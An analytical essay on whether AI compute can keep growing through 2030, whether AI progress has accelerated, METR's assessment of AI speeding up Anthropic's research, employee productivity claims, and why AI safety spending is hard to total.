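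Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) offers the best reply to these concerns. It concludes from a case study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Lenders have since provided nearly all of the money. About $15 billion pays for five data-centre projects. Another $34.5 billion buys Google's AI chips, called TPUs, through a separate company that owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

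That conclusion has held up so far, since no large company cut its plans in October for lack of money. But the arrangement depends on backing from Broadcom and Google, whose fortunes are tied to Anthropic's. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and Google's cloud revenue would fall together. Nearly $50 billion of debt is also a small test of whether borrowing can keep up with the trend, which would need about twenty times as much in 2028 alone.

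### A 2024 forecast for 2030

Whether the machines can be built is a separate question from whether anyone will pay for them. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), published by Epoch AI in August 2024, addressed the first question by examining four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency, the time chips spend waiting for one another's results. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, which would mean continued growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI compared this with peak annual growth of twofold for mobile phones and 3.3-fold for human genome sequencing.

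The forecast training run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025. If Grok 4's run was still the largest in mid-2026, the required growth from then on would be 3.8-fold a year. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so someone may already have done a larger run. Based on what is known, the forecast is on schedule, but with little margin.

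A developer would need roughly the equivalent of 48 million H100s to do the forecast 2 × 10^29 operations in four months. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world's total in January 2026 as just over 15 million. The largest data centre in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100 equivalents and cost $35 billion. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year until mid-2030, 48 million would cost around $600 billion.

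The run would account for only about $40 billion of that, because the chips would be used for other work during the rest of their five-year life. Still, one developer would need access to equipment worth most of what the four largest companies are spending in 2026. Sevilla and colleagues examined technical feasibility, but raising the money may be harder than meeting the technical requirements.

### Electricity and grid connections

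A data centre needs a large power connection, which can take longer to get than the building takes to construct. In its study of Anthropic's financing, Epoch AI notes that an empty field can't replace a site that already has power, permits and finished grid work. Such sites are scarce, which is one reason Anthropic's programme uses several developers that each already control some.

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. Demand for power grows more slowly than computing capacity because chips become more efficient. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold each year.

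If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, then, its power use must grow about 1.75-fold:

| Year | Power added worldwide | Cost at $32–50 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.5 GW | $0.2–0.4 trillion |
| 2027 | 13 GW | $0.4–0.7 trillion |
| 2028 | 23 GW | $0.7–1.1 trillion |
| 2029 | 40 GW | $1.3–2.0 trillion |

The lower cost is for New Carlisle. The higher one is an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in The Information, which argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both are current costs and may well rise as each gigawatt holds more advanced chips.

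The chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks American power supply can keep up. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, says he expects about 20 gigawatts of new supply a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. That would cover the world's AI additions until 2028 and half of them in 2029. Since much of the building happens outside the United States, electricity looks manageable for two or three years and doubtful after that. Money would run short at about the same time, because the analysts' plateau of $1.1–1.2 trillion would pay for the additions in 2028 but not in 2029.

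More pessimistic estimates often apply the growth rate of the whole energy system to AI. A teaching page from Stanford argues that usable computing capacity can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which it identifies as energy, at 15% a year. The principle is sound, but actual additions have been growing 2.5-fold. AI still uses a small part of the world's electricity, and AI companies can outbid other customers for more, so the 15% limit would apply only once AI's share was large.

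Judged by the 2024 forecast, electricity supply has so far made growth harder but has not stopped it. The 2030 run would need between 8 and 18 gigawatts, depending on whether the estimate starts from the average chip in service or from the chips at New Carlisle. That is far more than New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts, so developers would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

### Chips and memory

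Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and new ones take years to build. Memory is in the shortest supply. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites a warning by the investment bank Jefferies that only three companies still supply DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and that the shortage lets them raise prices.

This kind of shortage raises prices, which can increase capital spending without a matching increase in computing power. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named higher memory and storage costs among the reasons the company's spending will accelerate in the first half of 2027. If spending keeps growing 70% a year but compute per dollar stops improving, new capacity will grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, a slowdown that spending figures alone would not show.

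Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of reading a supply delay as lost enthusiasm. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, well short of the $50 billion it had planned. It explained that outside companies had delivered rented computing capacity late. Its cloud business Azure grew 48% over the year.

Suppliers have responded quickly to demand. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose about 65% in a single quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the computing power it shipped doubled because the new chips are more powerful. Developers also get more out of the chips they have. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown in new capacity since 2024, and a small dip in the latest figures may only mean that buyers are between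 two generations of Nvidia chips. So far chip manufacturing has kept up with the 2024 forecast.

The leading developers' computing power can also grow faster than the world's total AI compute if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of that total in 2025. If their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to 100% in about three years. They will never reach 100%, so this source of growth must weaken before 2029. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

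### Training data

A larger training run normally needs more data as well as more chips. Under the usual rule, developers get the most from extra computing power by enlarging the model and the data in equal proportion, so the data needed grows with the square root of computing power. A run using 400 times as much computing power as Grok 4's would need about 20 times as much data.

Meta trained the small, medium and large versions of Llama 3.1 on the same collection of text. Extra compute seems to have helped less because the data didn't grow with it, which would explain the flattening at the top of Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of model families. When the researchers corrected for this by counting only the compute that an ideally balanced run would have needed, a straight line fit the results better (R² rose from 0.906 to 0.949).

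AI capabilities have kept improving quickly, even though the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected public text to run short has begun. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which produces new training data as models attempt tasks. Owen (2025) also judged that the data limit could be overcome, in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's follow-up to the 2024 forecast. Data now looks like a weaker constraint than money or power, at least for subjects where a computer can check the answers.

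Less is known about latency than about the other constraints. The steps of a training run must happen in sequence, and adding chips doesn't remove the time each step spends passing results between chips. Runs 400 times smaller than those forecast for 2030 can't show where latency becomes a serious limit.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

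The results reflect the strength of feeling in those places more than in the country as a whole, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. A developer who loses a vote can also build somewhere else. The effect on the trend depends on whether the share of refused projects is steady or rising. Suppose local refusals remove a fifth of the capacity that companies would otherwise add each year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry reaches any given level only about three months late. But if the share approved falls by a further fifth every year, growth drops from 2.5-fold to twofold, and the delay gets longer every year.

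Refusals could have a larger effect than their number suggests, because sites with a good power connection are scarce and a developer may not find another nearby. The effect will also take time to appear. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project that voters blocked in November 2026 might have added capacity by late 2028, just as money and electricity start to look scarce. National regulation or an agreement among developers to slow down could delay new capacity further.

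### From slower compute to slower progress

Slower growth in computing power matters to a capability forecast only if it slows the models' improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) says that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

Whitfill and colleagues predict a stronger effect. In their model, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. They estimate the ratio from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, when both grew at nearly the same rate, and assume it stays constant. These rates are logarithmic, so halving compute growth means going from, say, fourfold a year to twofold.

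A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If progress runs at half speed from the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 on the old trend comes one year late, and one expected at the start of 2032 comes four years late. This is why the model gives a longer delay for an 80% horizon than for a 50% horizon of the same length. The 80% horizon reaches that length later, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown begins.

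The researchers tested two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the model as a second input, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption about returns to compute matters far more. If each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, as their data weakly suggest, a compute slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They did not model AI systems doing the research, and they assumed there would be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly without more chips.

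Their best-known projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, is already out of date. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about 40 hours, or one working week, in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings more. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in late 2027, before the slowdown that the model assumes.

This doesn't refute the link between compute and progress, because the leading developers' compute growth has not slowed. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, even though growth in the world's new capacity has fallen substantially since 2023. The projections behind the 2028 slowdown date from September 2025, and the companies have raised their spending plans since then. The slowdown in the model would now mainly affect milestones that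 are still far off. Naam estimates that Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of roughly four hours in the spring of 2026, which leaves more than five doublings to reach a month. At seven months per doubling, that would take until the middle of 2029, so a slowdown in 2028 would delay the last doublings.

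## Has the pace of AI progress changed, and is AI itself the cause?

Whitfill and colleagues left out the possibility that AI systems do much of the research, which could speed up progress even if compute grows no faster. There is good evidence that progress has sped up at least once since 2023. The evidence that AI caused the latest speed-up is weaker, and outsiders can't see most of it.

### Testing for a break

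A structural break is a change in the process that generates a series, so that a rule fitted to earlier data no longer holds. The simplest test for one compares a single straight line with two joined lines. If y is an index score or the logarithm of a time horizon, and t* is the date of the suspected break, the joined lines are

y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − t*)

The last term is zero until t*, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is how many times faster progress became. Anthropic looks for acceleration in its own models this way, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

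Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero turns them into one. A fair test therefore has to penalise the extra flexibility. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each quantity estimated from the data. Adding a break means estimating two more quantities (c and t*). With 12 models, the break must cut the sum of squared errors by about a third to get a better BIC than a single line. With 60 models, a cut of about an eighth is enough.

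Data series on AI progress rarely have 60 useful points. Suppose six models come out evenly over a year, and their scores scatter by about two points around a true trend of 14 points a year. A 95% interval for the slope would typically run from 7 to 21, which includes both half the true pace and a pace 50% faster. With twelve models over two years, the interval narrows to about 12 to 16. METR suggested in its original report that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but the essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on six data points. A few lucky releases would have produced much the same data, though later models supported METR's suggestion.

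Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst names the date in advance. An analyst who tries ten dates and reports the best one would have a 40% chance of a false alarm if the ten tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

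Fitting joined straight lines also assumes that the whole change in pace happened on one day. If progress speeds up gradually, a curve may describe it better. A hyperbola, y = a + b / (t0 − t), keeps getting steeper and goes to infinity at t0. An S-curve gets steeper, then flattens. All of these can closely fit the same few years of noisy data yet give very different forecasts for 2030.

One way to choose between the curves is to test them on data they weren't fitted to. The analyst fits each curve to the models released before some date, predicts the results of models released in the next six months, records the errors, then moves the date forward and repeats. A curve flexible enough to follow the noise will fit the earlier data well but forecast the later data badly. The test can't show which curve will hold over five years, because it only measures forecasts over a few months.

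### Three measures out of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this method on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, mostly on data from 2023 onward.

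The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line forecast best.

Epoch AI checked whether the apparent acceleration could be misleading. If companies release models more often, for example, each small step adds a point and the record can seem to be speeding up when it isn't. One version of the test therefore filled in the days between record-setting models, so that a busy month counted no more than a quiet one. Another check removed single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether a different curve would then perform best. The acceleration held up under these checks, but the exact curve remained uncertain. On each measure, several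 other accelerating curves forecast about as well as the best one, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate.

The winning pair of lines has one advantage over an ordinary break test: it sorts models by how their developers trained them, so nobody has to search for the best break date. But Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it separated them from the rest. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, and the test can't separate their effects. Developers gave models more computing power to answer each question, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning.

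WeirdML V2 may show no acceleration because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. Or progress on it may have accelerated undetected, since it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Naam's comparison of benchmark and workplace horizons is a reason not to assume the same speed-up elsewhere.

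AI is very unlikely to have caused this first acceleration by doing research. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, notes that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Popst dates that help to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex in the autumn of 2025, based on anecdotes, but even if it began a year earlier, it would have come after the acceleration. A new way of training models is a much better explanation. Popst adds that companies were expanding expensive methods from a very low base, which would make the faster pace temporary.

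### An S-curve fitted to METR's chart

None of Epoch AI's eight curves was an S-curve, so the test could have shown a slowdown only as a flatter second line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data and concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as further exponential growth.

Their simplest fit was a single S-curve through the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The inflection point, where growth stops getting faster and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had said that an S-curve would put this point far in the future.

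Their second model splits a model's ability into two technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ1 · B(t) · (1 + γ2 · R(t))

Here h is the time horizon, B(t) is the quality of the base model at date t, R(t) is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ1 and γ2 set how much B and R contribute. Both B and R follow S-curves. In the fitted version, B passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and R was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

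Ge and colleagues also proved something about multiplying S-curves in general. Before its inflection point, each one adds about the same amount to the overall growth rate, and afterwards it adds almost nothing. If several technologies mature one after another, the product keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a falling rate, and levels off when the last one is mature. An observer who saw only the total might extend it with confidence until just before it stopped. (In this simplified version growth can slow but never accelerate. The fitted version can accelerate, because reasoning contributes almost nothing at first.)

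| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

These errors appear to be in squared minutes, so the single S-curve typically missed by about five minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They measured every error on the same 15 models used to fit the curves, their two-part models have more adjustable parameters than METR's line, and METR had fitted its line to logarithms.

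Measuring error in minutes distorts the fit more than they suggest. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30 but would add less than one squared minute to the total error. An error of a factor of two on GPT-5 would add thousands. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and gives little weight to the early doublings, which are most of the evidence for exponential growth.

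Later models ruled out the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's harder tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a proportional increase would put the ceiling at about seven hours. Understanding AI reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, double that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was only five hours, below the ceiling, so that model alone was weak evidence against the curve. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, well above the ceiling.

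The two-part model held up longer. Its forecast was nearly the same as METR's exponential until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about four hours. In the model, reasoning could at most double the horizon after its inflection point in June, and base models could add less than one further doubling. That puts the ceiling below 17 hours, or about 26 hours on the harder tasks. Astra passed that ceiling within three months of the predicted slowdown.

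Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, rather than offer a firm forecast of their own, and said that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going. That breakthrough may have arrived with agents trained on long tasks, or reasoning may have had more room to improve than 15 data points could show. Adding a third S-curve would make the model fit again, but if a new curve is added whenever the old ones prove too low, the model can't predict when progress will stop.

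### Research that feeds on its own results

To ask whether AI is speeding up AI research, economists use a model in which progress takes effort and gets harder as it goes along. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and S the research input, the labour and experiments that go into improving them. Then, in suitable units,

growth rate of A = S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the return to extra research at a given time. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research input yields half the growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled.

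With a constant research input, growth must slow. If g0 is the growth rate at the start, the rate after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β · g0 · t)

With β at 0.5 and a constant research input, a growth rate of 100% a year falls to 50% after two years and 25% after six. To keep growth steady, the input has to keep growing, and in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of the input. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

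The equation also distinguishes a one-time boost from a feedback loop. If λ and β are both 0.5 and a new tool quadruples the research input once, efficiency growth doubles immediately. It then falls back gradually to its old rate as efficiency approaches four times the level it would otherwise have reached. An AI assistant that made every researcher more productive by a fixed amount would produce this kind of temporary acceleration.

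A feedback loop requires AI to contribute more to research as it improves. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research, and doubling A doubles the research that the same chips can do. S is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, its growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

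| λ | β | λ/β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months |

In the last row, AI-supplied research grows fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 41 months. Something would stop the growth before then, but the equation doesn't show what, or at what level. Nobody has a firm estimate of λ/β for AI algorithms, partly because the companies keep their research inputs and efficiency gains largely private. The threshold also matters only when AI supplies most of the research, because S grows much more slowly than A while people supply most of it.

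The most serious objection to this loop is that research needs more than thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as a combination of cognitive labour and compute for experiments. If the two are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a flood of AI labour soon runs into a shortage of chips. An illustration is

S = 2 · L · C / (L + C)

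where L is labour and C is compute, both starting at 1. Making labour 12 times as large raises the research input to 1.85. Making it infinite raises the input to 2. After that, only more compute helps. With easier substitution the ceiling rises or disappears, for instance if a thousand tireless AI researchers can learn from one experiment what people now learn from ten.

AI might also speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of compute. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider AI that speeds up technology and production across the whole economy. That could include chipmaking, although chip factories take years to build.

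The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, simulates this feedback in stages. AI first does more of the coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. Experiments also need compute, so faster coding alone has a limited effect. Later, AI improves what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, which gets more out of the same chips. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, with diminishing returns. Efficiency and training compute together produce better models, which then do more of the coding and choose more of the experiments.

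The loop makes the forecast very sensitive to a few numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. A simpler model is still sensitive to them. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with only eight parameters, which put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. That forecast dates from February 2026, before the evidence from inside Anthropic.

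### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For the *Independent Assessment*, METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR had data that outsiders normally never see. Its summary of the data, which TheZvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests.

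METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate is that AECI's growth rate has risen 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP reports that the company gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the period when reasoning models sped up progress. On METR's account, this is a second acceleration. The 95% interval is wide, as it should be, because the new slope comes from a single year of models. Unless the calculation allowed for break dates other than October 2025, the interval also leaves out uncertainty about when the break happened.

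Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of the report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. The technical document for Haiku 5.5 then put the pace at 1.7 times the old rate. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

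Those unreleased models matter more than the small difference between 1.7 and 1.9 suggests. TheZvi concedes that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. A steeper slope would bring distant milestones forward by much more than a single jump would. The steeper slope is the more convincing explanation largely because of three unreleased models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October, but outsiders can't test them.

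METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, the same share gives 1.2 to 2.6 times.

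All these figures compare Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. Comparing it with the pace Anthropic would have today without AI would give a different result. If ideas are getting harder to find and other inputs have not made up for it, Anthropic without AI would now be slower than it was in the past, and AI would be contributing more than the acceleration alone suggests.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears most directly on the feedback model, because the loop should stall if compute for experiments runs short. It is also one of the least certain findings, since METR's view of the bottlenecks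 changed several times as more detailed information came in, and METR says it is not confident in its conclusion.

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable ground for secrecy if the finding is true. But the secrecy also means the public has to take the 80% figure on trust, and McCandlish says only that AI is speeding up the research and that it is hard to say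 by how much.

### Other causes of the speed-up

Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. In the research equation, growth rises whenever research input grows faster than ideas get harder to find, regardless of who supplies the input. Anthropic's revenue and spending grew enormously in 2026, and it could use the money to hire people, buy training data and run more experiments. METR excludes only a change in the growth rate of training compute as an explanation. Training compute that grows fourfold every year may well drive much of the progress, but if it was already growing at that rate, it can't explain a change of pace.

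According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report, METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns mean that some other input would have had to grow remarkably. It lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and thinks those other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also says AI's contribution has grown over time, so its 80% estimate for October 2026 may not apply to the start of the acceleration.

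Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company was catching up on methods its rivals already used, or made a few poor bets, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Comparing Anthropic with the rest of the industry would help distinguish a catch-up from the effect of AI assistance, because a catch-up would appear only in Anthropic's numbers, while AI assistance should speed up every company with similar models.

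An apparent change of pace could also come from the index used to measure it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's report, Benjamin Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the top of Epoch AI's. Todd thinks coding by agents matters more for a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. But a company that concentrates on coding agents will rise faster on that index even if its overall rate of progress is unchanged.

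Todd also gives a reason time horizons might accelerate. Many people expect that an AI which has learnt the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks will manage tasks of several months with little further training. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If that chance falls by equal steps, from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1%, the 50% horizon rises by growing amounts, from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. An accelerating time horizon is therefore weak evidence that research has sped up. The AECI does not have this particular problem, since it isn't measured in hours.

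METR says its estimate may also be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. In March, METR had found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests. But METR also thinks that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates have risen again recently. Because the errors could go either way and most of the evidence has been removed, an outsider has little basis for adjusting METR's estimate.

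### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger productivity gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and the polls measured individual gains rather than the whole company's.

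METR has good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises an experiment METR published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers carried out 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's agents are far better than the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown no longer applies, but better tools don't make people better at estimating how long they would have taken without them.

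Later surveys have the same weakness. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the experiment. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little information about the level of risk.

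The phrase "12 times as productive" has no agreed meaning. An employee answering a poll may mean only that a particular script now takes five minutes instead of an hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter definition to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under that definition, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, for each hour on the clock. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

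Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR dispute this conclusion. The value of extra code depends on how well it substitutes for other work. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output with everything else unchanged. If researchers were already short of ideas or chips, the extra code might add almost nothing.

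The same reasoning could reconcile the polls with METR's estimate. In the illustration with labour and compute, twelve times the labour raised the research input only 1.85-fold, because compute stayed the same. With λ at 1, progress would also be 1.85 times as fast. The match with METR's 1.9 is a coincidence, since other equally plausible numbers would give 1.3 or 4. Still, Anthropic's employees could be right about their own work while the company progresses only about twice as fast as before. In that case compute is already limiting the feedback loop, which is hard to reconcile with METR's failure to find a bottleneck. If the employees are instead exaggerating, compute may not be a constraint yet, and further gains in AI labour would speed up progress more.

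## How much is spent on AI safety, and can that spending be projected?

If AI research is speeding up, safety research has to speed up too or fall behind, so forecasters want to project both. Large technology companies report their capital spending every quarter, but nobody keeps a comparable record of safety spending, and two careful estimates for the same year can differ severalfold.

### Why there is no agreed total

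Much of the work serves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power. They would count work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather mistake safety work for capability work than the reverse. That makes sense for a rule meant to limit capability research, since companies would have a reason to relabel it as safety work. But using the same rule to measure safety spending gives a figure that is too low.

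Safeguards on products raise a similar problem. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 4% of its computing power for research with little effect on capability, and another 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse. Counting the screening as safety work would double the share of computing power the company devotes to safety.

Most of the relevant budgets are also private. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, although it told investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

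Some companies contribute computing power or model credits instead of money. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain £200 million in credits for using their models, as reported in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The companies sell what they are donating, so the donations probably cost them less than the face value.

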